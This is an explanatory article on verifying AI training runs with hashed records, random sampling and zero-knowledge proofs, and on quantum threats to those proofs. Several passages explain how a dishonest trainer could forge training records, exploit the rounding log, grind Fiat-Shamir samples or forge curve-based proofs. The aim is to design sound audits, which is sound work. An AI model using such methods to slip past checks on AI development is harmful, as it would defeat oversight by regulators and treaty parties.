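Proving every operation of a large training run takes far more computation than the run itself, whether the proof uses curves, hashes or lattices. A trainer can instead keep a hashed record of the run and let the auditor choose at random which parts to check. This reliably exposes a trainer who cheats in a substantial share of the run, but will probably miss one who cheats in a single step. The auditor can check the chosen parts by rerunning them or by asking for a zero-knowledge proof, and neither method requires elliptic curves.

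### Freezing the record before drawing the sample

1. Before the run, the trainer publishes hashes of the initial weights, the dataset and the training procedure.
2. During the run, it hashes the weights at regular intervals, and possibly intermediate values such as activations. Each new entry also includes the hash of the previous entry, so changing one entry would change all later ones.
3. At the end, the trainer sends the last hash, which freezes the whole record.
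4. Only then does the auditor reveal which parts to check.

The trainer must commit to the record before the auditor chooses which transitions to check. Suppose the trainer of the one-weight model replaces the weight 3 with a stolen 5 and continues from there, giving the record 0, 2, 5, 4.5. Only the transition from 2 to 5 is false, so an auditor who checks one transition at random finds it a third of the time. A trainer who knew the auditor's choice in advance would put the false transition somewhere else.

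If a fraction f of the items in a record are false, one random check misses them with probability 1 − f, and k independent checks all miss with probability (1 − f)ᵏ, regardless of the record's length. With f = 1% and k = 4,605, that probability is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. The same number of checks is much more likely to miss false items when they are rarer.

| Share of false items | Missed by 1,000 checks | Missed by 4,605 checks | Checks needed for 10⁻²⁰ |
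|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.004% | 10⁻²⁰ | About 4,600 |
| 0.1% | 37% | 1% | About 46,000 |
| 0.01% | 90% | 63% | About 460,000 |

The last row covers a trainer who inserts poisoned data into ten of 100,000 steps. Swapping in a stolen model can take only one false step. Checking 1,000 of the 100,000 steps gives a 1% chance of detecting that step, and a 99% chance would require checking 99,000.

Cankaya argues that a low chance of detection can still deter a *covert adversary*, one who wants to cheat only if nobody finds out. Deterrence works if the probability of detection times the penalty exceeds the expected gain from cheating. But if the gain is $50 million and the chance of detection is 1%, the penalty has to exceed $5 billion.

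### Rerunning parts of the run

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues introduced the best-known version of this idea in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The trainer saves checkpoints of the weights at intervals, along with the data points used between them, signatures of those data, and details such as the learning rate. The auditor picks some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, retrains from the first in each pair, and compares the result with the second.

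GPUs of different types round differently, so the auditor has to accept small discrepancies. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) requires each recorded θᵢ₊₁ to lie within a tolerance ε of g(θᵢ, x), where g is the update rule and x is the data.

A forger can exploit that tolerance. Suppose ε is 0.01 and a thief has stolen a model with the weight 3.5. The thief writes a record that climbs from 0 to 3.5 in 400 equal increments of 0.00875, and declares a learning rate so small that retraining hardly moves the weight. Every segment the auditor reruns then ends within 0.01 of the recorded value. The auditor can block this trick by having the trainer fix the learning rate in advance, but others exist. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites several papers in which researchers forged such records or found cases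 where the check fails. One follow-up is *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022).

Forgery is even harder to rule out in Shavit's inspections of AI chips. A thief has only the final weights, but a trainer who broke the rules also has the true training record and may be willing to spend more than the original training cost on a fake one. Shavit leaves a provably secure method as an open problem and suggests some practical defences. Auditors can keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. The trainer can also commit to its settings and the order of its data at the start, before it knows which weights the chips will log. This kind of commitment doesn't easily extend to reinforcement learning, where the model generates training data during the run.

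### Exact reruns and disputes

Srivastava and her co-authors remove the need for a tolerance by making two different GPUs produce identical weights. The trainer and auditor both compute in 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each layer, which removes most differences. The rounding fails when a value lies close to a rounding boundary. For example, if the trainer gets 2.4999 and the auditor gets 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3, and the two runs then diverge.

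The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such borderline values, and the auditor copies the choice. The log must leave out values close to a whole number, because if the trainer rounds 2.0001 down to 2, an auditor who has 1.9999 and also rounds down gets 1.

This gave identical weights on three types of GPU, both for an image network with 23 million parameters and for fine-tuning GPT-2 with 117 million. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 values per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. The log for one GPT-2 step is about 20 MB, compared with 2.78 GB for the weights and other data that proof-of-learning would store. For the image network that Kaizen proves, training and auditing together took six seconds per iteration, which is 150 times faster than the 15 minutes reported earlier for Kaizen.

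In the *optimistic* scheme, the auditor repeats the entire run instead of sampling it, which catches even a single false step. The scheme gets its name because an audit takes place only if the client becomes suspicious. The trainer and auditor use the hashed record to settle disputes. If their final hashes differ, they compare the hashes halfway through the run, then halfway through the half where the disagreement began, and so on. With 100,000 checkpoints, they need about 17 comparisons to find the first interval on which they disagree. A judge with little computing power can rerun that one interval and decide who is lying, and a trainer who refuses to answer loses the dispute.

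A dishonest trainer that knows the auditor's GPU and finds n borderline values could still use the rounding log to choose among 2ⁿ slightly different models, all of which pass the audit. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a weak attack because every one of these models comes from the declared data and procedure. They have not yet adapted their method to training spread over many machines.

### Keeping the weights from the auditor

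Whoever reruns a step needs the weights and the data, so Srivastava and colleagues' scheme works only with auditors whom the trainer trusts with its model. Shavit instead proposes an isolated cluster that both sides trust. The trainer loads the data there, and the cluster checks them against the published hashes and reruns the chosen segments. Only the verdict leaves the cluster.

Rival states may not find any chip they both trust, so Cankaya's design has several machines repeat the same computation and compares their outputs. Each side relies on simple hardware of its own. The verifier's devices on the network cables send out only signed hashes, and the trainer can check this because it receives a copy of everything they send.

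Exact comparison can't show whether a mismatch came from cheating or from a faulty chip that flipped a bit in an honest run. If the parties excuse every mismatch as a hardware fault, cheaters will claim faults too, but if they excuse none, a real fault could make an agreement collapse. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate mismatches.

### Sampling inside a zero-knowledge proof

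With a zero-knowledge proof, only the trainer has to see the sampled data. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* mentions two early systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that prove randomly chosen parts of a training run. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang's *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026) proposed a design for the largest models. Baker and colleagues had reported an estimated overhead of about 500,000 times for proving training in full.

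1. The trainer publishes one hash that covers the initial weights, the dataset and a private specification of the training procedure. The auditor picks some training examples, and the trainer proves one complete step on them. This *genesis proof* shows that the specification describes a computation the trainer can actually run.
2. At every step, the GPUs compute Merkle roots of six arrays per layer, including the layer's input and output, and add them to a chain of hashes. Devices on the cables between servers separately hash the traffic.
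3. The auditor signs the end of the chain and then reveals a secret seed to which it committed before the run. The seed determines the steps, layers and entries to check.
4. The trainer loads the stored weights, repeats a chosen step on its GPUs, and passes the values to a zkVM. The zkVM doesn't repeat the step. It checks that the values belong to the published roots and recomputes only the sampled entries.

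Without the network devices, a trainer could make up a consistent record of a run that never took place. When the sample includes a value that one server sent to another, the proof must show that value under both the trainer's root and the device's. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues prefer a passive tap that the auditor owns to network cards with signed firmware. The cards would be easier to deploy, but a trainer who compromised the firmware could falsify the observations. Neither the tap nor the cards can detect traffic between GPUs inside the same server.

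Unlike the provers described earlier, this one checks the GPUs' floating-point arithmetic. It splits each number into sign, exponent and digits and proves that the GPU rounded correctly, which takes about 90 constraints (equations in the proof) for one multiplication and addition. Sumcheck doesn't work with this kind of rounding, so the zkVM recomputes 4,605 random entries of each matrix product, adding the terms in the order the GPU used.

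### The estimates for a model with 405 billion parameters

For Llama 3.1 405B, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints per sampled step, compared with 5.5 × 10¹⁸ if the zkVM checked every entry. A cluster of 1,024 GPUs that proves a billion constraints per second would take about seven hours to prove a sampled step. Recursion would then merge the proofs for all the layers into a single proof of about 200 KB.

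The figure for the full step looks too high. The calculation assumes a single sequence of 2,048 tokens. At six operations per weight and token, the step takes 5 × 10¹⁵ operations, half of them multiplications. At 90 constraints per multiplication, the full step would take 2.2 × 10¹⁷ constraints, so sampling would reduce the number of constraints by a factor of about 8,600. The published figures imply a factor of about 210,000, although the paper gives 82,000.

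The design is practical only because the trainer proves so few steps. A GPU that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second could process the sequence in about 12 seconds, but the sampled proof takes over 7,000 GPU-hours, roughly two million times as long.

A real training step also covers far more than one sequence. The run took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which corresponds to about 16 trillion tokens. If it had 100,000 steps, as assumed in the estimate, each step processed about 156 million tokens, and the gradient of every weight is a sum over all of them. Recomputing the sampled gradient entries exactly would then take about 6 × 10¹⁶ constraints, roughly 2,000 times the estimate. The auditor could sample sequences as well, but that would add another way to miss a deviation.

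Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest a mix of small and large checks, at $2 per GPU-hour:

| What the trainer proves | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost of one check | Checks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 | 10,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 | 500 |
| Six consecutive layers, forward or backward | 11 minutes | $360 | 100 |
| A full step | 7 hours | $14,000 | 10 |

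This costs about $326,000, or 0.33% of an assumed training budget of $100 million. It gives much less certainty than the figure of 10⁻²⁰ suggests, because that figure applies only to a single matrix product that the auditor has already picked. If a trainer falsified one of the roughly 2,650 matrix products in each of 1,000 steps, the whole mix would catch it only about one time in six. Proving 1,000 full steps would reduce the chance of missing it to about 0.004%, but would cost $14 million. Attention outputs take more work to recompute, so the zkVM checks only 500 of them per layer, and a deviation in 1% of a layer's outputs has a 0.7% chance of passing even in a fully checked step.

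### Measured and unmeasured overhead

The trainer can answer a challenge only if rerunning a step reproduces every bit, so it has to train deterministically. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the end-to-end slowdown for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100 GPUs. The slowdown was 1.6% with sequences of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% with 4,096 and 8.2% with 8,192. Most of it comes from the backward pass of the attention layers, where a GPU normally adds up results in whatever order they become available.

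They estimate that hashing adds 0.5–1.5%, bringing the total overhead for the 405-billion-parameter model to 2–10%. This hashing estimate assumes an optimized program that doesn't exist yet, and a simpler version took 1.6–3.3%. The total also leaves out *tensor parallelism*, which is common with very large models and splits each matrix product across several GPUs in a server. The deterministic settings they tested for tensor parallelism cut communication bandwidth by 64–89%, and they propose writing new software to avoid this.

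Storage limits how long the auditor can wait. The weights take 810 GB per step, so the proposed store of the last 100 steps needs 81 TB. Keeping all 100,000 steps would take 81 PB, not counting the optimizer's internal values. The trainer could keep occasional checkpoints and recompute the steps between them, or the parties could divide the run into windows and finish checking each one before the trainer deletes its data. If the trainer can't open a chosen entry, the auditor must reject the record rather than pick another entry. Otherwise, a cheater could claim to have lost the evidence.

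Hardware faults would also make honest trainers fail some checks. At one silent error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, a run of 10 million GPU-hours would have 100 to 1,000 errors. When the trainer reruns a challenged step without the original error, the new hashes don't match the recorded ones. If the errors fall in different steps, an auditor who checks 1,000 of 100,000 steps would find one to ten such failures on average.

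Nobody has yet proved backpropagation for a full language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call this the riskiest of their 13 open problems, and set a model with a million parameters as the first target. zkDL and Kaizen already cover backpropagation in networks of 10 million parameters, but they use finite-field arithmetic. Another unsolved problem is matching the bytes on a network cable to the numbers in the trainer's arrays, because the communication software splits the data and partly adds it up in ways that depend on its settings. The design also doesn't yet cover reinforcement learning, training across several data centres, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The proposed schedule of about 36 months to a working prototype depends on progress on all these problems.

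### Counting operations

The design is better suited to proving that a run stayed within a compute limit than to proving most other claims. The trainer commits to a maximum number of operations before the run, and the proof for each sampled step checks a running total against that maximum. Although the other steps have no proofs, the specification and the number of steps determine the total, so a trainer can hide computation only by misstating the model, the data or the number of steps.

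- *A larger model.* Wider weight matrices have a different Merkle tree, so opening one initial weight exposes them. Extra layers would change both the gradients and the amount of network traffic.
- *More data.* If the trainer uses α times the declared data, a randomly opened input belongs to the declared dataset with probability 1/α. Two openings catch a tenfold excess with 99% probability, and 49 catch an excess of 10%.
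- *More steps.* The network devices count the exchanges between servers, and the auditor compares this count with the length of the chain.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that these checks cost $15,000 to $25,000 per run, compared with $7 to $14 million for checking 500 to 1,000 full steps. Sampling works because exceeding the limit by a large amount changes a large part of the record. The checks apply only to servers whose cables the auditor can observe.

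### What the method assumes about quantum attackers

The record is secure only as long as nobody can find collisions in its hashes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use SHA-256 for the network traffic and Poseidon for the trainer's own data. Their reference zkVM is RISC Zero. An auditor worried about quantum attackers should skip its optional Groth16 wrapper.

The sample must also stay unpredictable until the record is frozen. If the auditor publishes a hash of its seed before the run, the seed has to be long. A quantum computer could find a 64-bit seed with about 2³² hash evaluations. At one millisecond each, that takes 50 days, less time than a large training run takes. A 256-bit seed prevents this.

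Deriving the sample from the record's hash, as in Fiat-Shamir, would be unsafe here even without quantum computers. If a false record has a 0.004% chance of escaping detection, a trainer would find a version that passes after about 23,000 attempts, or roughly 150 with a quantum search. The auditor or a public source of randomness must therefore supply the sample, and each trainer gets only one attempt.

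Finally, the observations must be authentic, so the network devices' hashes need post-quantum signatures, like the chip logs discussed earlier. The frozen record needs one too, because a trainer who could forge the auditor's signature after the seed became public could write a new record whose false steps fall outside the sample and claim that the auditor had frozen it. Publishing the final hash in many places before the auditor reveals the seed would also prevent this.

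## How long a proof about training must stay unforgeable

A proof about training has to be unforgeable when somebody relies on the check. An elliptic-curve proof is good enough today if a regulator checks it on the day the trainer makes it, because as far as anyone knows, nobody has a quantum computer that can break the curve. If a court first checks the proof in 2036, forging one may be easy by then, so the court would need to be able to tell that the proof is older than the first such computer. Estimates from 2026 suggest that breaking the curve takes between about 10,000 and 500,000 physical qubits, while today's most advanced processors have a few hundred.

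### Dating an old proof

A quantum computer built in 2032 can't change what an auditor correctly accepted in 2026. Soundness therefore isn't vulnerable to the attack that many warnings about quantum computers describe, in which someone copies encrypted data now and decrypts it later. The computer's owner can still make a false proof in 2032 and claim that it dates from 2026, but a timestamp prevents this.

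1. In 2026, the trainer hashes the proof together with the statement, the public parameters and the verifier's code.
2. A timestamping service puts all the hashes it receives that day into a Merkle tree and publishes the root where many people will keep copies. The company Surety has printed such hashes in the *New York Times* since 1995.
3. In 2036, the trainer presents the proof and its Merkle path. The auditor recomputes the root, compares it with the old newspaper, and runs the verifier.

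If everything matches, somebody had an acceptable proof in 2026, when nobody could forge one. To cheat, an attacker would need a forged proof that matches the old root, and even a quantum search couldn't realistically find one with a 256-bit hash.

The date must not depend on elliptic curves. If the service signs the date with an elliptic-curve key, an attacker who can compute the key in 2036 can sign the date "2026". A root stored in Bitcoin's blockchain is safer, because miners secure the order of its blocks by solving hash puzzles. Babbush and colleagues calculate that a quantum miner would compute only 0.25 trillion hashes per second even if it could run SHA-256 in a microsecond, while a common mining machine computes 110 trillion. Ethereum's validators agree on its history with elliptic-curve signatures, and an attacker with the keys of more than two thirds of them could finalize contradictory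 histories. A root stored on Ethereum is therefore convincing only if people have kept independent copies of the old blocks.

An auditor that has kept its own copy of the proof since 2026 doesn't need a timestamp to know that the proof is that old. Other people can't tell whether the auditor added the file to its archive last week, so a proof that might be used in court needs both an archived copy and a timestamp.

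### Where a timestamp fails

Timestamps don't protect auditors who keep accepting new proofs under old parameters. An attacker who has the trapdoor by 2033 can forge a proof that year and get a genuine timestamp for it. Auditors therefore have to reject every curve-based proof without an old enough timestamp, including proofs from honest trainers who never timestamped theirs.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as old enough. Suppose a trainer timestamped proofs in 2027, 2029 and 2031, and the first announcement of a capable quantum computer comes in 2032. All three proofs seem safe. If documents later show that a government had such a machine in 2030, the 2031 proof loses its value, although people may have relied on it for years. Babbush and colleagues expect quantum computing programmes to become less open as they get closer to building such a machine, and consider it conceivable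 that the first sign of one will be thefts on a blockchain. If an attacker used the machine only to forge training proofs, there would be no such thefts to notice.

Finally, a timestamp protects a finished proof, but not a curve-based commitment that the trainer still has to open. In the earlier KZG example, 52G was the commitment to X² + 3. Its timestamp shows that the point existed in 2026, but an attacker who knows the trapdoor in 2036 can still open it to any value. This matters for a base model because each later fine-tuning proof starts from the commitment to the base weights.

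The trainer can fix this while the curve is still secure. It commits to the same weights again with a hash-based scheme over the same field, derives a random point from a hash of both commitments, and opens both at that point. The two openings must give the same value. Because the point is random, a match shows that both commitments contain the same weights. The trainer timestamps this record, and later proofs refer only to the hash-based commitment. The trainer needs the old weights to make the second commitment, so it has to keep them until then.

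### Three estimates from 2026

Quantum hardware makes errors too often for long computations, so an error-correcting code stores each reliable *logical* qubit in many *physical* ones. The number of physical qubits an attack needs depends on the circuit, the code, and the hardware's error rate.

All three estimates are for curves with 256-bit coordinates, mainly secp256k1, which Bitcoin uses for signatures. Babbush and colleagues describe two circuits, one with 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and one with 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. They assume superconducting hardware that makes one error per thousand operations and takes about 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate. The attack would then take 18 to 23 minutes on fewer than 500,000 physical qubits. Their paper has since been published in *PRX Quantum*.

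Schneier on Security's *Breaking 256-bit Elliptic Curve Encryption with a Quantum Computer* (2022) reported an earlier estimate of 317 million physical qubits for a one-hour attack. That estimate assumed the same error rate, type of code and reaction time of the control electronics. The number of qubits therefore fell more than 600-fold in four years through better algorithms and error correction, without more optimistic assumptions about the hardware. Designs that assume different hardware have needed fewer qubits for some time. *Performance Analysis of a Repetition Cat Code Architecture* (2023) estimated that an attack would take nine hours with 126,133 "cat qubits", which suppress one type of error by design.

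*Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (Cain, Xu and colleagues, 2026) considers a quantum computer made of neutral atoms that lasers hold and move. Because any atom can interact with any other, the design can use error-correcting codes that need only about three or four physical qubits per stored logical qubit. The smallest version has 9,739 atoms. The attack takes about 264 days with 11,961 atoms and ten days with about 26,000, because the larger machine can carry out many gates at once. Cain and colleagues call this faster design preliminary. They assume that one round of error correction takes a millisecond, whereas a recent experiment on a smaller machine took several. At five milliseconds per round, the ten-day attack would take 50 days. The abstract names the curve P-256, but the gate counts come from Babbush and colleagues, who tested their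 circuits on secp256k1.

The third estimate, from the company IonQ, is for trapped-ion quantum computers. In *Computing 256-bit elliptic curve discrete logarithms in 26 days*, Häner, Tripier and colleagues (2026) translated the whole computation into the basic operations of one machine design. IonQ estimates that each attempt would take 19,397 physical qubits and 25.7 days.

Published figures for how often an attempt succeeds differ. Quantum Computing Report gives a proven minimum of 40.7% and a less rigorous estimate of 63.3%. *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) quotes 55.3% and 86.1% from the same work. Quantum Computing Report's figures are both about 0.735 times the corresponding figures in the paper, so they probably also include the chance that a hardware error spoils the run. At 40.7%, an attacker would need about 63 days on average, and 231 days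 for a 99% chance of success.

| Estimate | Hardware | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneier on Security, 2022 | Surface code | 317 million | 1 hour |
| *Performance Analysis of a Repetition Cat Code Architecture*, 2023 | Cat qubits | 126,133 | 9 hours |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | Superconducting | Under 500,000 | 18–23 minutes |
| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | Neutral atoms | About 26,000 | 10 days |
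| Cain and colleagues, 2026 | Neutral atoms | 11,961 | 264 days |
| Häner and colleagues, 2026 | Trapped ions | 19,397 | 25.7 days per attempt |

### Who made the estimates, and what exists

Most of the people behind these numbers would benefit if quantum computers seemed close. Seven of the nine people in Babbush's group work at Google, which builds superconducting machines, and another works at the Ethereum Foundation. All nine people on the neutral-atom paper list the company Oratomic as an affiliation. Everyone on the trapped-ion paper works at IonQ, which also sells protection against quantum attacks. *IonQ Compiles Shor's Attack on secp256k1 Down to 19,397 Ions* (2026) notes that the trapped-ion paper came out on the day of IonQ's investor meeting and a product launch.

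These interests are a reason to distrust the companies' schedules more than their gate counts, which outsiders can check. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) reports that the open circuits from June need resources comparable to those of Google's secret ones. Guang and colleagues at the University of Colorado use IonQ's gate and qubit counts as the baseline for their own design.

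Outsiders can't yet check whether the hardware will work at this scale. Cain and colleagues report that neutral-atom experiments have trapped about 6,100 atoms without computing on them, and have run error-corrected computations on up to about 500. *Resource Estimation for Fault-Tolerant Quantum Programs* (2026) cites a *Nature* article from this year that describes a trapped-ion machine with 98 qubits. IonQ's design needs almost 200 times as many qubits, working reliably for weeks. IonQ says in *We Just Published the First Full-Stack Blueprint for Breaking 256-Bit Elliptic-Curve Signatures* that no machine capable of the attack exists today.

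### From Bitcoin's curve to BN254 and BLS12-381

None of the three groups made a detailed estimate for the pairing-friendly curves that most neural-network provers use. BN254, one of these curves, has coordinates almost as long as those of secp256k1. But secp256k1's prime, 2²⁵⁶ − 2³² − 977, is so close to a power of two that reducing a number modulo it takes little computation. BN254's prime has no such form, which may be one reason Babbush and colleagues expect an attack to need moderately more resources.

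BLS12-381 has 381-bit coordinates, so some registers must be about 50% larger. Babbush and colleagues' circuits use roughly 4.5 logical qubits per bit, so this curve would need about 1,700. The exponent the attacker wants has only 255 bits, though, so the number of point additions hardly changes. If the work for each addition grows with the square of the coordinate length, the attack needs about 2.2 times as many gates and would take 40 to 50 minutes on the superconducting machine instead of about 20. This is a rough extrapolation, but it suggests that the larger curve would delay an attack very little.

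### A slow machine is enough

To steal a Bitcoin payment in transit, an attacker has to find the key within about ten minutes. Quantum computers built from atoms or ions are probably too slow for this, because their basic operations take 100 to 1,000 times as long as those of superconducting qubits. An attacker who wants the trapdoor of a proof system has much more time, because the parameters stay the same for years. If auditors still accept a KZG reference string from 2023 in 2033, even the 264-day machine has enough time. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) confirms that one successful run is enough to recover a discrete logarithm.

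A patient attacker can also use less reliable hardware. Guang and colleagues split the attack into 102 shorter runs and combine their results on an ordinary computer. Each run uses 1,246 logical qubits and 11.9 million Toffoli gates. The product of these two numbers is a measure of how many chances a run has to fail. It is 3.87 times smaller than for IonQ's single run, so the hardware can make logical errors almost four times as often. But all the runs together use about 31 times as many gates as one IonQ attempt and would take just over two years at IonQ's speed, though the attacker can divide them among several machines.

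Researchers are also still reducing the number of logical qubits an attack needs. *ECC Attack Circuit Drops to 835 Logical Qubits* (2026) reports that a Chinese team cut the number from 1,333 to 835 in just over three months. Circuits with very few qubits can need far more gates, but this matters less for an attack on fixed parameters than for an attack on a payment.

### Deadlines, forecasts and doubts

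IonQ plans to build a fault-tolerant machine with 10,000 physical qubits in 2027 and says its roadmap reaches the size needed for the attack in about 2028. These dates are the company's own plans, not an independent forecast. Google aims to move its own systems to post-quantum cryptography by 2029.

The US standards institute NIST proposed in 2024 to discourage the weaker elliptic-curve schemes after 2030 and to disallow all of them after 2035. An executive order of 22 June 2026 sets earlier deadlines for federal agencies. Their most important systems must use post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Issues Executive Order to Fast-Track Post-Quantum Migration*. CyberScoop's *Trump executive orders speed up post-quantum migration, boost industry* gives 2035 as the previous deadline. The earlier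 date for key exchange makes sense because attackers can already collect encrypted data. The order mentions this risk in the text reprinted in Embedded Computing Design's *President Trump Announces Executive Order 14412* (2026). Signatures, like proofs, only need to resist forgery when someone relies on them.

Neither deadline mentions proofs of computation. MeriTalk's *Quantum Executive Orders Send Clear Signals, Experts Say* reports that the order also calls for a rule that would hold contractors to NIST's standards by the end of 2030. NIST has not standardized any SNARK or STARK, so a regulator who wants quantum-resistant training proofs would have to ask for them explicitly.

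Experts disagree widely about when a quantum computer will be able to break today's common public-key cryptography. For the 2024 edition of an annual survey, Michele Mosca and Marco Piani asked 32 experts how likely this was within ten years. The average was between 19% and 34%, depending on how Mosca and Piani interpreted the answers. The survey predates all three estimates from 2026, so the same experts might give higher numbers now.

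Some researchers doubt that large quantum computers will ever work. The mathematician Gil Kalai has long argued that noise will prevent quantum error correction from reaching the necessary quality. Recent experiments in which larger codes made fewer errors are evidence against this, but they used far fewer qubits than breaking pairing-based SNARKs would require. In 2025, Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus reproduced published quantum factoring records with a 1981 home computer, an abacus and a dog. They object that the records used numbers chosen to be easy to factor.

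Babbush and colleagues disagree with this kind of argument. They say small demonstrations are a poor guide because, once a design has overcome its scaling problems, there may be little time between breaking a 32-bit curve and breaking a 256-bit one. An auditor who waits for a convincing public demonstration may therefore have too little time to replace its proof system.

### Mosca's inequality in three cases

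Mosca is also known for a rule about when to start switching to new cryptography. Let x be the number of years for which something must stay secure, y the number of years the switch takes, and z the number of years until a capable quantum computer exists. If x + y > z, it is already too late to switch in time. For proofs, y matters because trainers keep making curve-based proofs until the switch is complete, and people may rely on the last of these for another x years.

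For a licence decision this year, the agency checks the proof and decides within a month, so x is about 0.1 years, and a single decision needs no migration. Even if IonQ keeps to its schedule, z is about two years, so a curve-based proof is enough. A timestamp costs almost nothing and covers a later appeal. The licensing programme as a whole is less safe, because if the agency took about five years to change its verifier, as federal agencies have for their signatures, it would still be accepting new curve-based proofs in 2031.

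**A ten-year treaty.** If the parties may reopen any declared run until the treaty expires, x is ten years for the first proofs. Migration time doesn't add to this, because migration would happen during the treaty and the proofs aren't needed after it ends. Taken at face value, the survey puts the chance of a capable quantum computer appearing in a ten-year period at roughly one in five to one in three. Timestamps could protect proofs made in the early years, but not new ones made in year eight if such a machine existed by then. The parties would also be states, which are among the most likely owners of a secret quantum computer. They should therefore use hash-based proofs from the start.

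**A base model with certified descendants.** Suppose a developer proves the training of a base model in 2026, keeps fine-tuning it, and gets a certificate for the last descendant in 2033 that is valid for three years. The certificates then depend on the base model's proof until 2036, so x is again ten years. Redoing the proof in a hash-based system could take more computation than the original training run. The developer can instead timestamp the old proof and link the old commitment to a hash-based one. If it does this by the end of 2027, the curve only has to remain secure for about another year. If it waits until the end of 2031, it has to hope that nobody builds a quantum computer that can break the curve in the next five years.

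### What developers have announced

The clearest plans come from blockchain projects. Babbush and colleagues report that Ethereum's researchers are looking at hash-based replacements, including FRI, for the KZG commitments in its data-availability system, and expect them to use more bandwidth and storage. Ethereum doesn't yet have built-in functions for verifying post-quantum proofs. Even after it adds them, contracts that contain a pairing-based verifier won't change automatically, so each project will have to replace its own.

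Starknet, a network that processes transactions for Ethereum, already uses hash-based proofs. Zcash's developers are discussing a transition that would let users recover their funds after a quantum attack. Litecoin's developers considered STARKs for private payments but rejected them because they required too many resources. Luke Parker, a developer of the private currency Monero, has called for a moratorium on developing new quantum-vulnerable protocols.

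Among general-purpose provers, RISC Zero and ProveKit let users skip the Groth16 wrapper, and a16z has announced a lattice-based version of Jolt. Machine-learning provers like zkLLM are research prototypes, so a trainer who needs a quantum-resistant version can't simply wait for an update, and may have to replace the commitment scheme and have the result reviewed before relying on it.
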